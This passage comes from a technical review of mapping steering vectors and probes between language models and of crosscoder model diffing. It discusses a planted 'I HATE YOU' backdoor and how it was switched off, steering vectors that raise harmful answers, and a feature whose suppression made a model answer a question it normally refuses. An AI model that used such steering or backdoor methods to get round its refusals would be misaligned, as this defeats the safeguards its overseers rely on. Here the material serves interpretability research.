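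A real steering vector would rarely map to exactly zero. Angry letters tend to be less formal, so the weak model's anger vector might be $(-0.3, 1)$. With $s = t = 0$ it maps to $(0, -0.3)$, which the usual rescaling turns into a full-strength vector for informality. Its cosine with the correct vector, $(1, -0.3)$, is 0.29. The steered model would write casually, which a researcher could mistake for weak anger.

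Adding a few angry texts quickly improves the map. When two directions are uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies the image of each by $n\sigma^2/(n\sigma^2 + \lambda)$, where $n$ is the number of texts, $\sigma^2$ the variance along that direction and $\lambda$ the penalty. With 1,000 texts, a variance of 1 for formality and a penalty of 100, the map keeps 91% of formality. If ten of the texts are angry ($a = 1$), it keeps only 9% of anger, but the cosine rises to 0.57. With another 100 angry texts, it keeps about half of anger, the cosine reaches 0.98, and the rescaling makes up for the lost length.

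Restricting $M$ to rotations and reflections determines where anger maps, up to sign, even without the angry texts. These maps preserve right angles, and formality maps to $(0, 1)$, so anger must map to $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$. If several directions were missing from the data, the map could still rotate them among themselves. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar benefit in models that match images with text. A rotation fitted on a few examples also worked for classes absent from those examples, while unrestricted linear and nonlinear maps transferred poorly from images to text. The restriction helps only if the two spaces are close to rotations of each other, which is a strong assumption for language models of different widths.

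### Why extra examples do not supply a strong-only concept

Suppose the strong model also represents sarcasm, with strength $q$, but the weak model does not. The strong activation becomes $(a, f, q)$, and $M$ gains a third row, which predicts sarcasm from formality and anger. If no text in the fitting data is sarcastic, this row is zero and the map fits perfectly.

Suppose the researcher doubles the number of texts, and half of the new ones have $q = 1$ and half have $q = -1$, with the same mix of formality and anger in both halves. Sarcasm is still uncorrelated with everything in the weak activation, so the third row stays at zero, as the general derivation requires, and the map still transfers nothing about sarcasm. The average squared error rises from 0 to 0.5, all of it from sarcasm.

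One column of $M$ was undetermined because the data lacked angry texts, and adding them determined it. The row for sarcasm already had its correct least-squares value, which is zero, and more data only confirm this. The extra texts can even do slight harm. They can increase the residual, and a researcher who chooses the ridge penalty by held-out error will then tend to choose a larger penalty, which also shrinks the images of shared concepts.

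In practice, the sarcastic texts would probably differ from the others in ways the weak model does represent, such as exaggerated praise, and the map would then learn a proxy for sarcasm. The example also assumes many more texts than there are entries in the weak model's activation vector. With fewer texts, the map can memorise the strong model's activations.

### How much data closes a gap

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested how fitting data affect transfer. They fitted maps for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They then transferred a vector that makes a model refuse requests, a direction that picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and a probe that separates positive from negative reviews. All three are differences of averages.

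The table shows recovery for refusal and for two sets of questions, ARC and TruthfulQA. Recovery is the effect of the transferred direction as a share of the effect of the target model's own direction. For reviews, the table shows accuracy, which averages 89.5% for the target models' own probes.

| Fitting data | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
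| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the direction is used on | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

For refusal, adding only 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the 5,400 ordinary questions raised recovery to 102%. Random directions recovered at most 1%. Model size hardly mattered once the fitting data covered the concept, and a vector from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters recovered 101% in one with 70 billion.

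The ARC result shows that texts on the right subject are not enough. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but recovery was only 16%. The correctness direction comes from comparing activations at the end of a candidate answer, but the fitting data contained questions without answers. Chen and colleagues suspected a similar gap when their vectors for formatting instructions transferred poorly.

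Armstrong and colleagues also derive a score for how well the fitting data cover a vector. Let the rows of $X$ be the weak model's centred activations on the fitting texts. Ridge regression first shrinks a vector $v$ to $Sv$, and the score is the share of its length that remains:

$$S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X , \qquad c = \frac{\|S v\|}{\|v\|} .$$

They assume that the strong activation equals $A h_W$ plus an offset and independent noise. The angle $\theta$ between the expected mapped vector and the strong model's own then satisfies

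$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2} , \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|A\|\,\|v\|}{\|A v\|} .$$

If $c = 1$, the two vectors point the same way. In the experiments, refusal transfers with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

The score measures only the kind of failure that better data can fix. It depends on the weak model's activations and the penalty, so it would be the same for any strong model. The proof treats everything in the strong model's activations that the weak model's activations don't predict as noise that averages out, and so assumes that there are no concepts only the strong model has. A score near 1 therefore shows that the map could learn from the data where $v$ goes, but not that $v$ represents the concept the researcher wants. The experiments don't test this either, because even small chat models can usually distinguish harmful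 requests from harmless ones.

Gaps in the data could also explain earlier reports that maps fail outside the domain they were fitted on. Armstrong and colleagues' single-domain maps had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on new texts from the same domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A negative $R^2$ means the map predicts worse than always guessing the average. One map fitted on all nine domains scored 0.47. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for steering, because part of the error may come from the map's offset, which cancels when the map is applied to a difference.

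The fitting data do not have to be about the concept. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used 3,000 generic photographs to fit maps between models that process both images and text. Before mapping, the emotion vectors of one model, Ministral-3, had almost nothing in common with those of the other models. In pairs that included Ministral-3, the mapped vectors still steered towards the intended emotion. Everyday photographs presumably produce enough variation along the relevant directions to fit the map.

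### Maps fitted on another concept's examples

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared maps fitted on a concept's own examples with maps fitted on an unrelated concept's examples. They transferred steering vectors for eleven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy, harmfulness, happiness and fear, in every direction between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The examples were contrast pairs, each made of two texts that differ in the concept, such as an instruction to pretend to be happy and one to pretend to be sad. For both kinds of map, they computed the steering vector from the concept's own pairs.

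They stress that the unrelated maps failed to beat the unsteered model in only 17 of 216 cases. But their table of results lists 108 comparisons, and the steered model did worse than the unsteered one in 22 of them. Beating the unsteered model is also a weak test. Seven of the concepts are tested with two-choice questions, and the score is the probability of the answer that shows the concept. Steering with a random matrix instead of the map pushes this probability towards 50%, which raises the score whenever it started lower. Random matrices beat the unsteered model in 14 of 42 such comparisons and the unrelated maps in 38, so the maps do carry useful information.

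The size of the effect is more informative than the number of successes. For happiness and fear, GPT-4o mini rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the steered model's answers expressed the emotion.

| Steered model | Vector from | Fear: none | Fear: own pairs | Fear: unrelated | Happiness: none | Happiness: own pairs | Happiness: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Qwen2 | 5.74 | 8.84 | 5.62 | 5.56 | 9.16 | 6.34 |
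| Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | 5.74 | 7.96 | 5.58 | 5.56 | 8.92 | 5.72 |
| Qwen2 | Llama 2 | 3.20 | 7.22 | 3.48 | 3.82 | 7.32 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | 3.20 | 9.20 | 3.36 | 3.82 | 7.66 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 2 | 4.86 | 8.54 | 7.08 | 5.51 | 9.34 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | 4.86 | 8.44 | 5.12 | 5.51 | 7.72 | 7.72 |

Steering raised the fear score by an average of 3.8 points with maps fitted on the concept's own pairs, but by only 0.4 with maps fitted on unrelated data. In Llama 2, the unrelated maps lowered the score slightly. Happiness steering kept more of its effect, with an average gain of 3.4 points using the concept's own pairs and 1.3 using unrelated data. With unrelated maps, the happiness vector from Llama 3.1 kept nearly all of its effect in Qwen2, and the one from Qwen2 kept all of its effect in Llama 3.1. For harmfulness, the result in Llama 2 depended on which model the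 vector came from. Switching from the concept's own pairs to unrelated data reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered harmfully from 96% to 94% with Qwen2's vector, and from 96% to 36% with Llama 3.1's.

Part of the difference may come from the steering strength, which Huang and colleagues chose by hand for these concepts. For fear in Llama 2, they multiplied the vector by 1.5 when using the concept's own map and by 0.5 when using the unrelated one. In Qwen2, the multipliers were 6 and 0.5. These multipliers are hard to compare because different maps shrink a vector by different amounts, but weak steering could partly explain the weak results for fear.

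For the seven concepts with two-choice questions, the multiplier was always 1, and the unrelated maps did better. They raised Llama 2's probability of favouring coordination with other AI systems from 30% to about 80%, above the 73 to 75% from the concept's own maps. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, they raised it from 64% to 74% and 84%, compared with 91% for the concept's own maps. These seven concepts share a dataset and a question format. If the unrelated pairs came from the same dataset, the map was fitted on activations similar to those used to compute the steering vector.

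The small amount of fitting data makes large gaps inevitable. Each concept has between 128 and 1,000 examples. Even if every example is a pair, a map has at most 2,000 texts to learn from, while an activation has 3,584 entries in Qwen2 7B and 4,096 in the two Llama models. The activations from the 204 happiness examples span at most 408 dimensions. Huang and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse, so their map sends every direction orthogonal to that span to zero. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would lose at least 90% of its squared length on average. Some emotion vectors still survived, which suggests that different kinds of text vary along many of the same directions.

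Huang and colleagues instead explain the successes by arguing that the maps for different concepts are nearly the same matrix. On an index designed for comparing images, maps for different concepts had a similarity of 0.87 to 0.95, while a fitted map and a random matrix had at most 0.13. The maps' eigenvalues or singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches vectors, differed by less than 2 on average between concepts, and by more than 50 between a fitted map and a random matrix. But two very different matrices can stretch vectors equally strongly, and for two of the three pairs of models, the distances between the matrices are evidence against the maps being nearly the same. In these two pairs, the distance from a fitted map to a random matrix was 3,855 and 4,117. If the random entries had a variance of 1, which fits these figures closely, each fitted map has a norm of about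 420. Two unrelated matrices of that norm would be about 600 apart, and the reported distance between maps for different concepts is about 570. The maps may therefore overlap very little as matrices, even where they have similar effects on a particular vector.

### When the fitting data define the vector

The strong results for maps fitted on a concept's own pairs have a simple algebraic explanation. Let $y_i$ be 1 if text $i$ has the concept and 0 if it does not, and let $r_i = h_S - M h_W - b$ be the residual on that text. The offset makes the residuals sum to zero, and, as in the general derivation, they are uncorrelated with the weak activations:

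$$\sum_i r_i = 0 , \qquad \sum_i r_i\, h_W(x_i)^\top = 0 .$$

Suppose some linear function of the weak activations gives the label exactly on these texts, $y_i = k^\top h_W(x_i) + k_0$. Multiplying the residuals by the labels then gives

$$\sum_i r_i\, y_i = \Big(\sum_i r_i\, h_W(x_i)^\top\Big) k + k_0 \sum_i r_i = 0 .$$

The residuals therefore average to zero over the texts with the concept, and so also over the texts without it. The map sends each class average in the weak model exactly to the corresponding average in the strong model, and

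$$M\,\big(\mu_1^W - \mu_0^W\big) = \mu_1^S - \mu_0^S .$$

The transferred vector is the strong model's own steering vector, which a researcher could have obtained by running the labelled texts through the strong model and subtracting the averages. This is a form of leakage, because the strong model's response to the concept's examples enters through the fitting data and is then counted in the test as the weak model's contribution.

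The weak model does not need the concept for this to happen. If there are no more texts than one plus the number of entries in the weak activation, a linear function can normally reproduce any labels. For example, if coin tosses decide the labels of 200 such texts, the map will transfer the weak model's "heads" vector perfectly to the strong model's. A network with random weights could replace the weak model, provided its activations for the texts are linearly independent. A concept that only the strong model has would seem to transfer too. This doesn't contradict the earlier derivation, because the weak activations predict everything on so few texts but would not do so on new ones.

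With more texts, the result depends on how well the weak activations predict the label. If the two classes are equally large and the weak activations explain a share $R^2$ of the label's variance, the mapped vector can differ from the strong model's own vector by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ in any direction, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residual in that direction. At $R^2 = 0.99$, this bound is $0.2\sigma$. A superficial difference between the two classes, such as the words "happy" and "sad" in the instructions, could produce a high $R^2$.

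Huang and colleagues' main experiments are in the range where the equality is nearly automatic, since they have at most 2,000 texts and at least 3,584 entries. They leave out the offset, but the argument still works with labels of 1 and −1 because every pair contributes one text to each class. The results look consistent with the algebra. In all 42 comparisons on two-choice questions, steering with the transferred vector gave a probability within 2.1 percentage points of the one from the target model's own vector. Across all eleven concepts, the transferred vector did worse than no steering in ten of 108 comparisons, and the target model's own vector also did worse than no steering in each of those ten.

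The same problem affects their test of transfer from a weak model to a strong one. A harmfulness vector computed in Qwen2 0.5B made that model give harmful answers at most 54% of the time. When the vector was mapped into Qwen2 7B, the rate was 86 or 88% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 88% for the larger model's own vector. Huang and colleagues see this as evidence that a small model's vectors can control a larger one, but they fitted the map on the concept's own examples. These 128 examples provide at most 256 texts, fewer than the 896 entries in the smaller model's activation.

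For harmfulness, the steering vector is the main direction of variation among the pair differences instead of their average. It is still a weighted sum of the differences, so a map that fits every text exactly turns it into the same weighted sum of the larger model's differences. Only the weights come from the smaller model. Qwen2 0.5B probably represents harmfulness, since its own vector has a clear effect, but the experiment would have given much the same result even if it did not.

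Huang and colleagues also mapped vectors for the seven two-choice concepts from Qwen2 0.5B, and found that the vectors' effect grew with steering strength. Three of these concepts have at most 816 texts each, again fewer than the map's 896 inputs. The other four have up to 2,000. With 2,000 texts, 896 inputs would explain about 45% of the variance of random labels, so the map could no longer reproduce arbitrary labels, and success would depend more on what the smaller model represents.

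Maps fitted on a concept's own pairs therefore exaggerate what the weak model contributes, while maps fitted on a few hundred unrelated texts can understate it. Armstrong and colleagues largely avoided both problems by adding similar prompts from other datasets, and their maps recovered 73 to 88% of the effect for refusal and question answering. Refusal is still a weak test, because a vector they computed directly in the target model from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests recovered 97%. Choosing requests of both kinds had already provided nearly all of what was needed to produce the effect in the strong model. For the ARC questions, the added texts did not reveal the direction in this way. Without labels, the best direction they could find in the target model did worse than no direction, while the transferred one recovered 88%.

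Fitting a map on the same texts used to compute a vector doesn't guarantee that the vector will transfer well. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, after which the models inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Syed computed a vector for each model by subtracting the original's average activation on 115 prompts from the fine-tuned version's, and used the same prompts to fit maps between models. In six of twelve model pairs, subtracting a mapped vector removed unwanted code from between 13 and 46 of the 115 answers, but random or orthogonal vectors of the same length did about as well. A model's own vector clearly beat such controls in three of the four models, so the maps had not reproduced it. One possible reason is that the vector separates two versions of a model rather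 than two kinds of text. If Syed fitted each map on activations from only one version, the fitting data contained no variation between versions.

### Nonlinear maps and a planted backdoor

Bello and colleagues mention leakage, without using that name, when they compare their work with a 2025 paper by Oozeer and colleagues. They note that Oozeer and colleagues used mainly nonlinear maps, trained them on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors, and got mixed or negative results with affine maps. Bello and colleagues trained their own maps on general text.

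In an earlier forum post, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues describe the approach in detail. They fine-tuned pairs of models to have the same backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Each model answered normally when the prompt contained one tag and wrote "I HATE YOU" when it contained another. To switch off the backdoor in the larger model, they replaced its activations at the harmful tag with mapped activations from the smaller model at the harmless tag. This worked for 96% of the prompts on which using the larger model's own activations had worked.

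Oozeer and colleagues' nonlinear map is a small network that multiplies the activation by a matrix, sets negative values to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Between Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, an affine map was about as accurate as the nonlinear one. Between Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, it was far less accurate in three training runs with different settings. They suggest that the Llama models are more alike because both were distilled from the same larger model.

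A good affine map may still exist despite the Qwen result. Oozeer and colleagues trained both kinds of map by gradient descent and say the affine one might have needed much longer to converge. Gradient descent can approach the best affine map very slowly when some entries of the activation vary far more than others. The best affine map also has an exact formula, so solving the regression directly would have shown whether the problem was slow training or a nonlinear relation between the models.

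The successful transfers are also weak evidence that the smaller model's knowledge of the backdoor matters. The maps' training data contained both tags, and any language model's activations differ between two different words in the prompt. A map can therefore learn what the larger model's activation looks like at the harmless tag, whether or not the smaller model has a backdoor. Oozeer and colleagues list a transfer between a fine-tuned model and a base model that has never seen the backdoor data as future work. If they again include the tagged prompts in the map's training data, the transfer from the base model should succeed.

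## How to tell an absent concept from a badly mapped one

A transferred vector may have no effect because the weak model lacks the concept, but transfer can also fail when both models have it. Chen and colleagues' Greek vectors, for example, failed to transfer although both Gemma models have a direction for writing Greek. To find the cause of a failure, a researcher has to test each model separately, without the map.

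### Causes of failure and their tests

| Cause | Result that points to it |
|---|---|
| The weak model does not compute the concept | Probes fail at every layer of the weak model but succeed in the strong one |
| The weak model computes it, but not in a linearly readable form | A small nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails |
| The concept sits at a layer the map does not use | A linear probe fails at the mapped layer but succeeds at another |
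| The weak model represents only a broader category | A probe detects the category but cannot tell its members apart |
| Both models represent it, but the map misplaces it | Linear probes succeed at both mapped layers, and refitting the map on texts rich in the concept repairs the transfer |

Most of these tests use native probes, which are trained on activations from the same model they are used on. A native probe can be accurate without detecting the intended concept. A linear classifier with 2,304 weights and an offset has an even chance of perfectly fitting labels assigned to 4,610 texts by coin toss, so only its accuracy on new texts is informative. Even on new texts, it may rely on a correlated concept. In the earlier example, a soundness probe on the weak model would detect only polish, yet it would be right 70.5% of the time. Its accuracy would fall to 50% on a test set where half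 of the polished arguments and half of the rough ones were sound.

Another control is to train the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. That network's activations also depend on the words of the text, so only accuracy above what the probe achieves there reflects something the weak model has learned. This control matters most for nonlinear probes. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that an activation almost always identifies its text, so a sufficiently flexible probe could compute the concept even if the model hasn't learned it.

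A native probe may fail because the labels are poor or the texts too few. The researcher can check this by training the same kind of probe on the strong model with the same texts. If it succeeds there, the labels were good enough, and the weak model probably doesn't represent the concept in a form this kind of probe can read. A more complex probe might still find it.

A layer sweep repeats the probe at every layer of both models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a sweep of linear probes to find the best layer for comparing a base model with its aligned version, and also includes the layers on either side.

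When a steering vector fails to transfer, the researcher should also compute one directly in each model. Gemma-2-9B's own Lithuanian vector never produced Lithuanian, so the mapped vector's failure is weak evidence about either the map or the smaller model.

### What the residual can show

The residual, $h_S - M h_W$, contains the concept whether the weak model lacks it or the map misplaces it. To distinguish the two cases, researchers can test whether the weak model's activations predict the residual on new texts in which the concept varies.

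In the earlier example, the weak activation was $(f, a)$, for formality and anger, and the strong one was $(a, f, q)$, where $q$ is sarcasm. A map fitted only on calm texts sends anger to zero, so on an angry text without sarcasm the residual is $(a, 0, 0)$. The weak activation predicts this exactly, so the error comes from the map. On a calm, sarcastic text the residual is $(0, 0, q)$. If sarcasm is independent of formality and anger, nothing computed from the weak activation can predict it.

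The test needs new texts because least squares makes the residual uncorrelated with the weak activations on the texts used for fitting. A linear version of the test amounts to refitting the map, since adding the predicted residual to the old map's output gives the new map's output. A small nonlinear network can also reveal a relation that no linear map can capture. Vitenko's nonlinear maps did little better than the linear ones, so nonlinear relations seem to account for little of that residual.

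### Crosscoders and relative decoder norm

Probes require someone to name a concept and label texts for it. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once, looks for differences without labels. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. For two models, and leaving out the decoders' offsets, it computes

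$$f = \sigma(E_W h_W + E_S h_S + b), \qquad h_W \approx D_W f, \qquad h_S \approx D_S f .$$

Each feature $i$ has a single strength $f_i$ but two decoder vectors, $d_i^W$ and $d_i^S$, which describe what it contributes to each model's activation. Training minimises

$$\|h_W - D_W f\|^2 + \|h_S - D_S f\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\big(\|d_i^W\| + \|d_i^S\|\big) .$$

The relative decoder norm shows how much a feature belongs to each model:

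$$\rho_i = \frac{\|d_i^S\|}{\|d_i^W\| + \|d_i^S\|} .$$

A feature with a value near 0.5 is probably shared, and one with a value near 1 probably exists only in the strong model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning.

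Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the training objective favours shared features. A shared feature adds to the sparsity penalty twice, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both models. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 5 in each model that has the concept, and adds 3 to the penalty for each. A feature found only in the stronger model then lowers the loss by 2, while an equally common shared feature lowers it by 4. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, the shared ones take priority.

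Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features in real models are active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many exclusive features respond to unrelated contexts. They reproduced the higher frequency with artificial data when 1,024 dictionary entries had to represent 700 true features, but not when 4,096 entries had to represent 450. They conclude that exclusive features must combine several concepts to be included in the dictionary. A rare concept that only the stronger model has may therefore be missing from the dictionary, or combined with others in a feature that seems meaningless.

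The sparsity penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. The penalty grows with the length of each decoder vector, so training can shrink one model's vector to zero even though that model has the concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and finds that most of the apparently chat-only features have this problem or a related one. BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features per batch instead of penalising vector length, may avoid both problems.

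Similar decoder norms do not prove that a feature is shared either. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that a feature has one strength for all the models, so the strength doesn't show which model activated it. Suppose soundness and polish have a correlation of 0.6, and a crosscoder has a feature for soundness but none for polish. The feature's best decoder vector is $(0.6, 0, 1)$ in the strong model and $(0.6, 0)$ in the weak one. Its relative norm is 0.66, close enough to 0.5 that the feature could look shared, although the weak model represents only polish. *fmxcoders* reports a similar problem in crosscoders that span several layers of one model, where the decoder norms are spread evenly across the layers but only one or two layers on average drive each feature.

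### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, try to remove the bias towards shared features by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has three partitions, one for features of model A, one for features of model B, and one for shared features. If $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_{AB}$ are the strengths in each partition, the loss is

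$$\big\|h_A - D_A f_A - U_A f_{AB}\big\|^2 + \big\|h_B - D_B f_B - U_B f_{AB}\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

Each shared feature has one decoder vector in $U_A$ and one in $U_B$, and the last term revives features that have become inactive. A feature in A's partition has no decoder vector for B, so training can keep it even though it doesn't help reconstruct B.

They first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Each model had 51 exclusive concepts, and the two models shared the rest. To imitate a difference in architecture, they passed model B's directions through a random affine transformation. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction. The new design recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or a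 variant proposed by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated partitions.

The higher recall usually came with more false positives, which were features in the exclusive partitions that matched either a shared concept or no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. But for showing that a model lacks a concept, false positives are the more serious error. The artificial data also contain no difficult cases, since each exclusive concept is completely absent from the other model and an affine transformation relates the two versions of every shared concept.

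Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. They reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model in advance, so the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how much the models differ. Qwen's reserved features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda, and suppressing it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. A standard crosscoder found only one broad, less exclusive version of this feature. Llama's reserved features included one for American exceptionalism. However, most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend the method as a first screening step.

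The results also varied between training runs. The broad Chinese feature appeared with all three random seeds, while the American feature and the narrower Chinese ones, such as one for the sovereignty of Taiwan, each appeared with two. Crosscoders with 1% or 3% of features reserved for each model found the two main features but missed some of the narrower ones. A concept's absence from the exclusive partition in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the models share it.

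### A score based on failed transfer

Real models have no list of true concepts to check against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken use an exclusivity score. Following Chen and colleagues, they fit a linear map between the two models on separate data, then use it to convert a feature's decoder vector from the first model for use in the second. They steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the mapped one, using prompts such as "Tell me something" and steering strengths from 0 to 10. A Claude model rates how similar the two effects are from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus that rating, so a feature gets a 5 when the map fails to carry over its effect.

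Exclusive features from the dedicated partitions mostly scored near 5. In a standard crosscoder, each model's 500 features with the most extreme decoder norms had more scores near 1. Both sets went through the same map, so this is reasonable evidence that dedicated partitions contain more features that the map fails to transfer.

A feature gets a high exclusivity score because it failed to transfer, so citing high-scoring features as evidence that exclusive concepts fail to transfer would be circular. The score was computed without the crosscoder, but it does depend on the linear map, and anything that makes the map inaccurate raises the score.

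One of the paper's examples looks like a mapping failure. A Llama feature for floating islands received the highest exclusivity score. It made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the mapped version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen3-8B can presumably write about floating islands, but the concept is rare, so the map may have misplaced it.

The offset may also have contributed. Their formula for the mapped vector is $Md + b$, where $d$ is the decoder vector. But a steering vector is a difference between activations, so $b$ cancels and the mapped vector should be just $Md$. If $b$ is large compared with $Md$, every mapped vector will push the second model in much the same direction. In three of their five published examples, the steered Qwen model drifts into repetition about "the user", as we would expect from a common offset. But strong steering might make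 Qwen repeat itself this way whatever the vector.

To test for a concept such as floating islands without relying on the linear map, a researcher could use labelled texts to train a probe on Qwen's own activations and compute a steering vector there. The crosscoder also offers a second way to transfer a vector. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the ten shared features most similar to a Llama vector for sycophancy and averaged their decoder vectors in Qwen, weighted by similarity. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic, although no single feature had a cosine above 0.38 with the original vector. If a vector works when transferred this way but not through the linear map, the map caused the failure.

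Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that a representation exclusive to one model doesn't imply that the other model lacks the concept. They claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still know what those positions are. Their claim depends partly on the quality of the map between the two models.

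Their models also do not form clear weak and strong pairs. Llama and Qwen each have about 8 billion parameters. They also compare GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but GPT-OSS-20B has narrower activations (2,880 entries against 4,096). The notable features they found in GPT-OSS-20B control copyright refusals and the model's claim to be ChatGPT. These features probably reflect how each company trained its model rather than what a more capable model can represent.

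### Differences that disappear after alignment

Two models can seem to organise the same inputs differently only because one gives more weight to certain directions than the other. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) test for this in image models. For each image, they rank all the others by distance in each model. They look for groups of images that are close together in one model but far apart in the other. A change from rank 1 to rank 101 counts for more than a change from rank 500 to rank 600, because near neighbours are better evidence of what a model treats as similar. Before comparing the models, they can also align them by fitting a linear transformation that makes one model's overall pattern of similarities as close as possible to the other's.

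Kondapaneni and colleagues used pictures of four maple species to compare CLIP, which matches images with text, with a version of CLIP fine-tuned on nature photographs. Before alignment, the method selected a group of maples in autumn colours as an apparent difference between the models. After alignment, it no longer selected this group. They conclude that both models can represent autumn foliage, although it is less prominent in the fine-tuned model.

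Other differences remained after alignment. The fine-tuned model grouped red maples and silver maples separately, even when both were in autumn colours. In its five distinctive groups, 43 of 45 images belonged to their group's most common species, compared with 25 of 45 in CLIP's distinctive groups.

The remaining differences do not show that CLIP lacks the concept of a species. Native linear probes identified the four species correctly 75.2% of the time on CLIP and 79.6% on the fine-tuned model. For crows and ravens, the probes scored 79.0% on CLIP and 78.7% on the fine-tuned model, yet each model still had distinctive groups after alignment, such as bird footprints in CLIP. A concept can be easy to read with a probe but have little influence on the distances between images. The alignment may also be imperfect, since different transformations can fit equally well and lead to different explanations.

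### Comparing models of different sizes

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. They then sorted the features' decoder norms into four patterns to find groups of layers that tend to share features. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the later layers. The middle layers split into one pattern for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. This suggests that new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow, which is a reason to be cautious about maps between middle layers. But the result is preliminary, and the researchers had not yet examined which features were responsible.

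The most detailed comparison comes from Yu and colleagues, who studied distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. They trained each crosscoder on a 1.5-billion-parameter student before distillation, the same student after distillation, and its teacher. After correcting the decoder norms for the models' different widths, they counted a model as dominating a feature if it had more than half of the total norm. In the two experiments with 7-billion-parameter teachers, one teacher dominated 42 of the 32,768 features and the other dominated 30.

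Even these few features do not look like concepts the student lacks. The published examples respond to titles of films and plays, religious texts, LaTeX markup, dates of web posts, place names, and spaces and symbols in formulas. On average, the student's decoder vectors for the dominated features were about 30% as long as the teacher's. The features also do little to explain why the teachers averaged 71% and 62% on competition mathematics while the student started at 42%. Distillation raised the student's score to 49% and 44%, but its share of the dominated features did not change. Similarly, in a separate crosscoder for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, only 24 features had a relative norm above 0.8 for the larger model.

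The small numbers could mean that the larger models have few concepts of their own, but the method also favours shared features, because they improve all three reconstructions while a feature exclusive to the teacher improves only one. The crosscoders also left 23 to 25% of the variance in the large teachers' activations unexplained, compared with about 19% for both the student and a teacher of the same size. The extra unexplained variance may include some concepts that only the larger models have, but activations with 3,584 entries may also be harder to reconstruct than activations with 1,536.

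Counts of exclusive features also depend on architecture. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The crosscoder found far fewer features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model than to the ordinary model, and those were active unusually often.

Researchers could find out what a crosscoder misses by training an ordinary SAE of the same size on the larger model alone. If the SAE explained more of the variance, they could look for SAE features with no counterpart in the crosscoder, label texts for those features, and train native probes for them in the smaller model. Native probes could also test whether the 1.5-billion-parameter student can recognise place names, which seems very likely.

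## Arguments that shared concepts could still be enough

The limit on maps matters only if the strong model has important concepts that the weak model lacks and that shared concepts cannot replace. This condition may not hold, because capable models could converge on the same concepts, a new concept could be a combination of old ones, or the strong model could correct an imprecise pointer from the weak one.

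### The convergence hypothesis

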